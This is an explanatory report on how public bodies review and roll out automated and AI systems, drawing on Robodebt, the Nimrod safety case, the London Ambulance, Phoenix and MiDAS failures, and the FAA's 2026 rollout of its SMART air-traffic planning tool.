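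The Pentagon has its own guidelines because OMB's memorandum does not cover national security systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the military's responsible AI work, found that the office in charge lacked staff. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of 64 planned efforts, 29 were incomplete.

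The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI, so even if the three staff did nothing but review them, each use would get less than two working days a year. The division mainly supports the military services and does not review every project, but its size limits how many questions it can ask. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials GAO surveyed who were building AI tools did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The overseers' place in the organization is also a problem, because the office that contains the division is responsible for speeding up AI adoption and, since August 2025, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

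### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that several reviewers can be right about a bad system and still have little effect. The main account is the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

Australian welfare recipients reported their income to the Department of Human Services every two weeks. From 2015, the department compared these reports with the tax office's annual income figures and asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not supply old pay slips, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year and demanded repayment of benefits on that basis.

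Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims benefits only in the second half. The student's annual income is A$26,000. Spread evenly across 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so a student who owes nothing appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

By late 2016, Human Services was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year. The government eventually claimed about A$1.76 billion unlawfully from more than 430,000 people, according to the 2021 court judgment that approved a settlement. Several people had warned that the method was wrong:

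| When | Who objected | What they concluded | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law | Averaging did not fit the legislation | The proposal that went to Cabinet left this out |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services | The system was claiming money that people did not owe | Managers dismissed her concerns |
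| 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor changed the scheme |
| 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz | Averaging alone had no legal basis | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | The debts were unlawful | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

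The 2014 warning came early enough to prevent all the harm. It reached the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. Officials told him in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, although the plan still used averaging. The Commission found that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed, and so had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

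The later reviewers each lacked publicity, independence or a finished report. Carney's rulings bound Human Services in individual cases, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not use them. Clayton Utz depended on its client, which could choose not to ask for a final version. Human Services also paid the consultancy PwC almost A$1 million to review the scheme in 2017, but PwC never delivered its report.

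The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, published a report in April 2017. It criticized the department's letters and its treatment of recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The review relied on the department for its information, and the Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators. Ministers and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme, so the independent review probably helped it continue.

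The government had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, so stopping the scheme meant finding that money elsewhere. Most of the warnings also went to people who had proposed the scheme or were running it. The Solicitor-General's opinion was harder to ignore because it was formal, answered the legal question directly and arrived while a recipient, Deanna Amato, was suing. The government conceded her case in November 2019.

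OMB's rules would not have covered Robodebt, even if it had been a US system, because it was simple arithmetic. Canada's Directive would probably have applied, because it covers any system or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision. The broader scope is better for a review rule because the harm to a claimant doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

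A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It breaks an overall claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. It is meant to give reviewers a clear argument, which is easier to challenge than a pile of documents.

For the advisory stage, the benefits agency might argue that two offices can use the AI's recommendations for eight weeks without making claimants worse off. That depends on several conditions, for example that the AI is wrong no more often than staff, that staff correct at least half of its wrong recommendations, and that a manager can switch it off within an hour. The panel's 1,200 live claims support the first condition, but shadow mode provides no evidence for the second. Writing the argument down makes this gap visible, and the agency then has to test staff with planted errors in a rehearsal or limit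 its argument to what it knows.

UK regulators rely heavily on safety cases. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators prepare them. Under regulations made in 1992, operators could not run an installation until a regulator had accepted its safety case, a power that the AI rules do not give reviewers.

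However, a safety case can become routine paperwork. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case for the Nimrod military aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but presented the work as complete without disclosing those figures. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not look closely enough to notice. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

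The ministry had also engaged the defense company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to check the work properly before supporting it. The military's own accident inquiry identified a contradiction that a reviewer could have found quickly by comparing the safety case with the fault records. The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable, meaning that one might occur in the fleet's whole working life, but the records showed an average of about 40 leaks a year.

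In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment write them, with less reliance on contractors. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson was more skeptical, arguing in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that analysts should look for ways it could be unsafe. There was also little evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods.

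Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offered a partial reply in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want whoever writes the argument to record the doubts about each claim and how they were answered. For the benefits agency, one doubt might be that staff in the pilot offices corrected the AI often because they knew managers were watching. The agency could test this by planting errors in ordinary offices months later. This is an improvement, but it works best if someone else supplies the doubts, since QinetiQ could have signed off a list of weak doubts as readily as it supported the original safety case.

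### What gives a review force

Most of the evidence about effective reviews comes from failures, and nobody has compared many public bodies with different review rules. Still, the failures have enough in common to suggest what an agency should ask for.

The review should begin before the agency has committed money or promised savings. In 2014, the Australian government could have dropped Robodebt by withdrawing a budget proposal. By 2019, it also had to repay hundreds of thousands of people. For an AI system, the reviewer should see the test plan before any tests run, while exit criteria are still easy to change, because changing them later looks like obstruction. The reviewer could look again during shadow mode. Canada's review period of one to three months would fit within the 12 weeks that the benefits agency plans for that stage.

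Reviewers also need the raw records, including logs of individual decisions, and they should choose which ones to examine. If 3% of an AI's recommendations contain a particular fault, a random sample of 200 will contain about six faulty ones. A sample the project team picked to illustrate the system may contain none. The Ombudsman's investigation and the Nimrod safety case were both weakened by reliance on other people's descriptions. OMB allows an agency without direct access to a model to query it and observe the outputs, or to send the vendor test data and receive the results. Querying the model is much better for a reviewer, because the vendor does not control the answers.

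It is harder to decide how much power reviewers should have to stop a system. A reviewer with an absolute veto will probably refuse too often, because they are blamed for every harm the system causes but not for the longer waits claimants face without it. With no veto at all, a reviewer can end up like the lawyers of 2014. One compromise is to require the reviewer's written agreement before launch, but let the head of the agency overrule an objection after publishing the reasons. The official who runs the program should not have this power, since the review is meant to check that official.

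Approval should also expire, say after a year or when the vendor replaces the model, so that the system stops if nobody acts, as OMB intended with its April deadline. To prevent an agency from avoiding review by relabeling a system as lower risk, rules could require it to send each downgrade to the same reviewer and keep the old safeguard information online. Homeland Security's deleted fields show why that information needs to stay online.

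Publication lets outsiders do some of the reviewing. Researchers and journalists found many of the problems with the US inventories by comparing one version with the next. If Australia's tribunal had published Carney's decisions in 2017, lawyers could have cited them in thousands of other cases. For reviews that contain security details or personal information, Canada's plain-language summary is a reasonable solution. Publishing the reviewer's name and methods also puts pressure on the reviewer, because an adviser who knows that claimants' lawyers will read the report has more reason to check the logs before agreeing.

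Staff who object need protection, because they often see the fault first. Taylor learned what Robodebt was doing to people by handling their files. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by giving the media personal information about recipients who criticized the scheme, which gave others a reason to keep quiet. An agency can let caseworkers report problems to the reviewer without going through their managers, and require the reviewer to answer in writing. It can also bar managers from disciplining anyone for reporting in good faith or for using the switch that stops the system. Some reports will be mistaken, but a reviewer who has the decision logs can usually identify those within a day or two.

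## Why do large replacements of public systems fail?

Many public bodies want to add AI while they are replacing their computer systems. Large replacements often fail even when they don't involve AI, and a bad decision made during one is much harder to trace through the logs. Official inquiries into failures in London, Canada and Michigan, and audits of the US Federal Aviation Administration, are detailed enough to show which decisions left the public unprotected.

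### London's ambulances, 1992

In 1992, the London Ambulance Service was the largest in the world, and its control room had long run on paper. Call takers wrote the details of each call on a form, which a conveyor belt carried to staff who chose an ambulance, and a colleague alerted the crew by phone or radio. Managers wanted software to do almost all of this. The call taker would accept the ambulance the computer proposed, and a specialist would choose one only if none could arrive within 11 minutes. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), no other UK emergency service had automated so much.

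Consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for an off-the-shelf product, and longer for a custom one. Managers ordered custom software in August 1991 and set a deadline of January 8, 1992. Most of the suppliers they met questioned the date, but managers told them it was not negotiable. The winning bid was about £700,000 below the next one and included only £35,000 to develop the dispatch software.

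The service missed the deadline and introduced the system in parts. People still chose which ambulances to send, and printed call details served as a backup. In March 1992, the service's systems manager warned that nobody had tested the communications under a full load. The board had asked for his report but never received it.

At 7 a.m. on October 26, managers switched to full automation. The software was the same as the week before, but the inquiry listed eight changes to how the control room worked. Staff lost their paper records and the boxes of forms they used to track each vehicle. They sat in a rearranged room, away from colleagues they usually solved problems with, and treated London as one area instead of three. They also had to use the computer's proposals. The service still had 81 reported faults to fix, including two it had classed as causing severe degradation.

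To choose well, the software needed accurate data on where every ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews sometimes pressed the wrong button, and some radio messages failed to arrive. Staff had been correcting these errors by hand, but the new arrangement made that very difficult. The computer began sending two ambulances to one call, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. Each mismatch produced a warning, and the warnings slowed the computer and scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. Callers who had waited too long rang again, which added to the queue. The average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes, although the number of patients was below the daily average for October.

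Staff returned to the partly manual method on the afternoon of October 27. The next day, the health secretary told Parliament that the service had assured her it had acted to prevent a repeat (Hansard, 1992). A week later, the computer froze shortly after 2 a.m. because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out. The backup computer did not take over because the supplier had never set it up to work with the printers that the service had added as a stopgap. Staff went back to paper, and the disruption was small because the night was quiet.

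The inquiry stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. Some patients may still have died because of the delays, but little evidence supports the common belief that the failures caused about 20 deaths. *Safety failure*, a page on the University of Cambridge's website, repeats that figure. The most dangerous decision was to remove the paper backup on the same day that everything else changed.

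### Canada's Phoenix pay system, 2016

In 2009, Canada's federal government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes two large changes. The government moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and switched all 101 departments and agencies to new software called Phoenix. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisors with 460 at Miramichi.

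In 2012, the contractor, IBM, said the software would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge did not consider asking for more money. They instead removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, and cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. In June 2015 they cancelled the only live pilot because of major defects, and they did not reschedule it because that would have delayed the launch. A pilot is meant to find such defects, and finding them was a good reason to delay.

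The staffing plan also depended on each pay advisor handling many more files. Before the changes, an advisor handled the files of 184 employees on average. Officials expected this to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and to 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015, they knew the advisors at Miramichi could handle only about 150 each, largely because many were new to the job. The center could therefore manage 69,000 files, but it already had 92,000. The executives did not hire more advisors and gave the center another 92,000 files.

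Fourteen departments and agencies raised serious concerns about Phoenix in January 2016. The consultancy Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay rules and running the old system in parallel. Its report arrived 13 days before the launch, and the executives did not consider it. Another firm had reviewed the system's readiness by interviewing only project staff, from a list the executives had approved. Officials justified the launch by arguing that they lacked the money and, after the staff cuts, the pay advisors to keep the old system running.

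Canada's Phoenix pay system went live in February and April 2016. About 30% of employees had an error in their pay in early April, and 51% had one a year later. By June 2017, the government had more than C$520 million in overpayments and underpayments left to correct, and over 494,500 pay requests were waiting. The contingency plan was little help, because in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. The government had given up its main protection by cutting experienced advisors before it knew whether fewer people could do the work.

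### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013

Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013 with a $47 million system called MiDAS. Claimants later sued, and in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules that the agency had supplied.

When a claim conflicted with an employer's wage records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Its rules treated anyone who missed the deadline (10 days online, 14 on paper) as having committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant wrote that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which the software could not assess. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the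 amount, then took tax refunds and wages.

People had little reason to watch for these questionnaires after their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty because she had not replied. She acknowledged that she had deleted some of the agency's emails.

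The agency's adviser, the consulting firm CSG, had recommended that MiDAS suggest a decision and an examiner review it, but the agency let the computer decide alone. CSG was less careful when it proposed spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over time if nobody supplied credible information about them, the same shortcut that Australia used in Robodebt.

The agency also had fewer people to notice mistakes. It had laid off about 400 employees, a third of its staff, a year before the launch, according to Bridge Michigan, which describes MiDAS as their replacement. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) attributed the layoffs to an improving economy, since the state had hired temporary workers during the recession. Both reasons may have played a part. Michigan Public (2012) reported that a spokesman put the savings at about $35 million a year, and that a newspaper had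 found staff answered fewer than 10% of the calls to the agency's customer service lines that August.

Some of the errors came from moving the data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, carrying a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, describes records that the agency lost or corrupted during the move. In one appeal, a landscaper had accurately reported quitting his job less than two months before the launch, but MiDAS evidently did not have his report and accused him of fraud. In another, staff could not recreate a decision made on the old computer, so a judge could not hear the case. Officials would not confirm or deny a problem with the data. Judges had been pointing out the problem since the spring of 2014, but the agency did not stop the automatic findings until August 2015. By then, the backlog of appeals had peaked at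 more than 26,000, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from a partial review, in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). The final count appeared in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

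| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 findings and was refunding more than $20.8 million. It said most of the people it cleared of fraud had still received benefits they were not entitled to, so the percentages measure wrong accusations of fraud, not wrong claims of overpayment. Involving staff seems to have helped, but a 44% error rate is still very high. One likely reason is that staff could use the same rules as the computer, as the court found. Under those rules, a person would also treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

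Claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement (University of Michigan, 2024). In 2023, a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). Michigan hired Deloitte that year to replace MiDAS (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023).

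### Two attempts to rebuild US air traffic control

The FAA's big projects failed more slowly. In the 1980s, it began the Advanced Automation System to replace controllers' computers and displays across the country. The FAA set very ambitious requirements, such as allowing one key computer system only 3 seconds of downtime a year, and kept changing the requirements. This used up the time and money it needed to recover from mistakes. By 1994, according to GAO, the expected cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion and the expected delay had reached about eight years. The FAA then cancelled parts of the project and scaled back the rest.

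The FAA's NextGen program, which began in 2003, was meant to replace radar with satellite tracking and some radio conversations with digital messages. By late 2024, the FAA had delivered about 16% of the promised benefits for roughly $36 billion, according to the inspector general's closing assessment, reported in Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*. It had also cancelled a new voice system for controllers and cut back other programs. The FAA still expects benefits worth $36 billion to $63 billion by 2040.

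Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, drew on 50 audit reports to explain NextGen's difficulties to Congress. The FAA had no workable plan and had not made important decisions about how technologies would fit together. It went ahead with individual programs anyway, so it lost the chance to find mismatches while they were cheap to fix.

Both projects wasted years and a lot of money, but the FAA kept its old equipment working and did not force controllers onto a system that could not cope. That probably spared passengers the kind of failure that London's patients suffered. But the old equipment keeps aging, and much of it was still in use when the FAA began another overhaul in 2025.

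### How the safety margin disappears

Changing many things at once makes it hard to find the cause of a fault. Eight changes, like those in London's control room, can combine in 256 ways, and nobody tests them all. When the cause is unclear, managers can blame whoever they already distrust. London's managers repeatedly accused ambulance crews of misusing the system, but the inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought misuse could have been at most one of many causes.

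An AI model makes such faults even harder to trace, because it tends to produce a plausible answer from bad data. Suppose an old claims database leaves a field blank when a claimant has no second employer, and its replacement fills in a zero. Ordinary software might crash or print an obvious error, but a fraud model trained on the old records might rate those claims as riskier. Staff would see only that fraud flags had gone up.

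Old offices also depend on rules that nobody has written down. Canada's pay department never gave other departments a full list of the functions it planned for Phoenix, so they could not point out what was missing. In London, ambulance stations had often decided for themselves which crew to send. Managers expected the software to end this habit, but crews kept doing it, and the computer reported another mismatch with each substitution. In Michigan, CSG complained that examiners were reluctant to accuse people of fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. That reluctance probably protected claimants until automation removed it.

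A model trained on past decisions may learn some of these unwritten rules, which is an advantage over ordinary software. But the agency won't know if the next version has lost one of them.

Public bodies also tend to spend the savings before the new system works. After Canada had cut its pay advisors, delaying the new pay system meant finding both money and staff. AI makes early cuts more tempting because a pilot can show large time savings within weeks. Suppose a tool halves the time per claim in a pilot, and the agency cuts its adjudicators from 200 to 100. If the tool saves only a quarter of the time in ordinary offices, the agency needs 150. With 100, a third of incoming claims join the backlog every week. Miramichi's pay advisors similarly had more work than they could finish.

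The last protection against a failed replacement is the ability to return to the old system, and the agencies differed most on this. London restored its earlier method in less than two days because staff had used it the previous week. Canada had too few advisors to run its old system, and Michigan could not recover some of its old records.

An agency that adopts AI can lose the ability to return to its old system without anyone planning it. A vendor may withdraw the old model, or staff may lose the skill to work without AI. If an AI has been rewriting case notes for a year, reinstalling the old software will not restore the original notes unless the agency saved them.

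### Rewriting old code with AI

Many government systems still run on COBOL, a language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. AI can now translate such programs much faster than people can, so agencies may see it as a way to avoid a long replacement project. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the Social Security Administration's software off COBOL within months. Its sources expected this to require generative AI. The Social Security Administration had earlier planned to take about five years. This was only a plan, so it doesn't show how well a rewrite on that scale would work.

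Translated code is easier to test than most AI used in public decisions because the old program supplies the expected answer. An agency can run both programs on ten million past payments, have a computer compare every result, and convene a panel of experts only if some results differ. If none do, the rule of three puts the rate of differences for similar payments below about 1 in 3 million, with 95% confidence.

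That test covers only the rules that those payments used. For example, a benefit that Congress pays only in recessions may not appear in recent records, and a mistake in that part of the code would surface when millions of people needed the money. The agency should include records from unusual years and write artificial cases for rules that no record uses. The comparison also treats every quirk of the old program as correct. Some quirks are mistakes, others exist because a court ordered them, and the code may not show which.

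A fast translation can also leave an agency with millions of lines of code that no employee understands. AI is probably more useful earlier, when it can describe each rule in the old code in plain language. Staff who know the program should then confirm each rule or explain why it exists before they retire. The description will be valuable even if the agency never replaces the program.

### Replacing one part at a time

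The main alternative to a single cutover is to replace a system piece by piece behind a stable interface. An interface is the set of requests that one piece of software can send another and the form of the replies. It is stable if it stays the same when the software behind it changes.

A benefits agency might begin by placing a small program between its staff's screens and the old system, which at first passes every request to the old system. The agency then builds a new component for one job, such as looking up a claimant's past earnings, and sends it the same requests. Staff continue to see the old answers while the agency compares the two. Once the answers match for long enough, the agency starts using the new component, but can switch back if something goes wrong. It then moves on to the next job.

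London's inquiry recommended something similar for the next dispatch system:

| Phase | What the computer does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Records the call, finds the location and prints the details | Choose an ambulance and alert the crew as before |
| 2 | Also shows where each ambulance is and whether it is free | Choose an ambulance using this information |
| 3 | Also sends orders to the crew's terminal and suggests an ambulance | Decide whether to follow the suggestion |

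Call takers would send ambulances on their own only once everyone had full confidence in the suggestions. The inquiry thought the first phase could start within two to three months, but that the whole system would take up to four years. Each phase would be useful even without the next, and none would begin until the previous one had been shown to work.

This method is slow and can be expensive. Keeping the old pay system for two more years would have cost Canada about C$140 million in expected savings, plus the cost of the system and its staff. Phoenix cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, so the delay would probably have been worth it, though a much longer one might not have been. The agency also has to keep people who understand the old system, and they may leave for jobs with better prospects.

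Faults often appear where the old and new parts meet. In London, the vehicle-tracking supplier gave the dispatch developers a faulty formula, and the system failed to identify every 53rd vehicle until October 1992. MiDAS could not read documents scanned into a separate store, so the faxes some claimants sent in their defense had no effect. If an agency keeps addresses in both an old and a new database, and 1 in 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims ends up with two different addresses, ten payments a week could go to the wrong address. A program that compares the two databases every night would catch most of these mismatches.

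The interface can also preserve the old system's mistakes. If that system allows only one employer per claimant, an interface that copies this limit will impose it on every new component. A project that replaces parts for years may also drift from its original purpose. NextGen narrowed to a gradual replacement of aging equipment, which the inspector general found less transformational than the original plan.

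An agency that also wants AI should first replace the databases the model depends on and let them run for a few months, so that staff learn what normal results look like. It can then add the model as another component, starting in shadow mode. If the number of fraud flags suddenly rises, the agency can disconnect the model while payments continue, provided it still has enough staff to check claims without it.

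## What happened when the FAA launched an AI tool during its overhaul?

In September 2026, the FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART while it was replacing much of the equipment that US air traffic control runs on. It planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days before using it nationwide, but expanded its use to the whole country after 50. Three days later, a botched router installation led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. The agency has ruled out SMART as a cause, and the evidence so far supports that conclusion.

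### An overhaul without a master schedule

The overhaul followed a midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. The Transportation Department announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System that May, and Congress provided $12.5 billion in July. The first phase covers communications, radar, weather and training equipment, and the FAA plans to finish it by December 2028. The agency expects to modernize its voice radios nine years earlier than first planned, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), which came out a week before SMART's launch.

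GAO found that the first phase had 11,389 separate project schedules and no integrated master schedule. A master schedule shows which jobs depend on others and which crews will be at the same site. Without one, the FAA had planned installations for several projects at the same sites, generally without coordinating them to reduce disruption to controllers. If a radar feed fails after two crews work at a center in the same week, technicians have more than one recent change to investigate. Officials said they intended to fix the problem but could not say when.

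The cost estimate had gaps too. Officials gave GAO a figure for each program in the first phase but could not supply the analysis behind it. The figures also left out the government's own costs, most of the first phase's operating costs and the whole second phase, for which the FAA says it needs about $10.2 billion. GAO recommended a reliable lifetime cost estimate and an integrated schedule, and the department partly agreed with both. On December 2, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a detailed estimate and schedule now existed and that he would send them that week, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*.

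### What SMART does

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) forecasts where airspace will be overcrowded and suggests ways to avoid the congestion. It uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. For example, if storms were going to push 60 flights an hour into a block of airspace that can handle 45, SMART could predict this hours ahead and suggest new routes or departure times for 15 of them.

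SMART uses predictive machine learning instead of the generative kind behind chatbots, as Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Some lawmakers worried that it might "hallucinate" safety information, but that is probably the wrong word, since the tool is more likely to make a bad forecast.

Several people see each suggestion before it takes effect. According to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (2026), specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the airline can also accept or decline a new route.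 In staged-rollout terms, SMART is in advisory mode.

The FAA bought SMART as part of a larger replacement. The FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026) describes Flow Management Data and Services as the new technological backbone of the command center, and SMART as an enhancement within it. In June 2026, the Boston company Air Space Intelligence won a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million for both. Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use a similar tool from Air Space Intelligence to plan flights, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

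FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later told Congress that the agency had identified SMART as a tool it could test with airlines while the broader system was in development. This lets users try the tool early, but it reverses the safer order of replacing the data systems before adding AI. The FAA will need to validate SMART again when the new backbone changes the data the tool uses.

### From three airports to the whole country

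On June 16, an FAA adviser said SMART was on track for a September launch, although the agency had not announced a vendor and still had to define key functions. He described a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The FAA announced the contract on June 22 and launched the tool 13 weeks later. As with the FDA's Elsa, officials had a launch date before they had shown what the tool could do.

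Limited operations began on September 21 with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool was meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety, and that Duffy said the department would "slow roll" it. The 90-day evaluation would have ended around December 20.

A telecommunications failure overshadowed the AI tool's launch. A circuit blew at the FAA's facility in Philadelphia, and when staff tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a construction crew had cut it. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

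In October, the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On November 10, it announced its expansion to all 22 en route centers, which manage high-altitude traffic across the country. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

Those savings are encouraging, but 180 flights in 50 days is fewer than four a day, in a system that handles up to 45,000 a day. The average covers only the rerouted flights, not any effect on other aircraft already using the new routes. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 60, by the rule of three.

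Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. As with the UK planning tool, a high acceptance rate does not show whether the recommendations were good. To find out, experienced planners would have to judge a sample of them blind.

### The objections

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and could not judge its effect on the workforce, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA built SMART for planners, but controllers handle the aircraft that arrive by the new routes. Controllers are likely to know which blocks of airspace are harder to work than the traffic count suggests, so consulting them early would have been an easy way to find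 faults.

On October 9, more than two dozen House Democrats wrote to Duffy and Bedford asking them to pause the tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation or test report, and several sources had told them that frontline safety staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. They asked whether an official had formally decided that SMART was ready for service, whether anyone had signed a safety risk document, and what results would make the 90-day evaluation a success. According to Pope, the FAA's announcement of the nationwide expansion did not address their questions about safety testing and training. Transportation officials did say that phased testing, employee training and assessments had come first, but outsiders cannot judge how demanding those were without a published report.

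The lawmakers also asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact AI. OMB presumes that traffic control systems are high-impact, so its seven minimum practices would apply. The FAA could argue that SMART only advises, but that would be hard to defend if managers elsewhere follow its suggestions as often as Atlanta's did, because the output would then look like a principal basis for their decisions. The FAA would also have difficulty claiming OMB's exemption for small, short pilots, since SMART covers all 22 centers.

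The choice of Washington also drew criticism from Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman whose district includes Reagan National. He called the region's airspace one of the most complex in the world, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. A talk with Bedford eased some of his worries, but he still wanted independently verified testing, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

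The FAA's choice to start in busy airspace had some justification, because a tool that predicts congestion has little to do in quiet airspace. But the agency could have learned how SMART performed in busy airspace by running it in shadow mode across the country. Planners would have known within hours whether a predicted bottleneck appeared, much sooner than a benefits agency or a cancer screening program can check its predictions. The first live site could then have been a moderately busy one.

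The most serious allegation came on November 24, after the expansion, when 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about the speed of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The reports are unproven, but if they are true, the retaliation probably matters more than any missing document, because staff who fear for their jobs will not report bad suggestions.

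### The FAA's answers

Bedford defended the rollout in testimony to a House aviation subcommittee on December 1, MeriTalk reports. He said SMART operates separately from the systems in towers and en route centers, and that controllers keep authority over the distance between aircraft. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* similarly calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems.

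This is a good answer to the fear that AI will steer aircraft into each other, because a controller would also have to miss the danger before they collided. It does less to address concerns about workload. If SMART misjudges a storm and planners send 15 extra flights through airspace that is short a controller, the remaining controllers have to keep them all apart.

The FAA also stresses that people approve every change. Three groups review each recommendation, but they may rely on the same forecast, so an outdated weather feed could mislead all of them. Each group may also assume the others have checked. The FAA could test these reviews by planting errors in a simulator.

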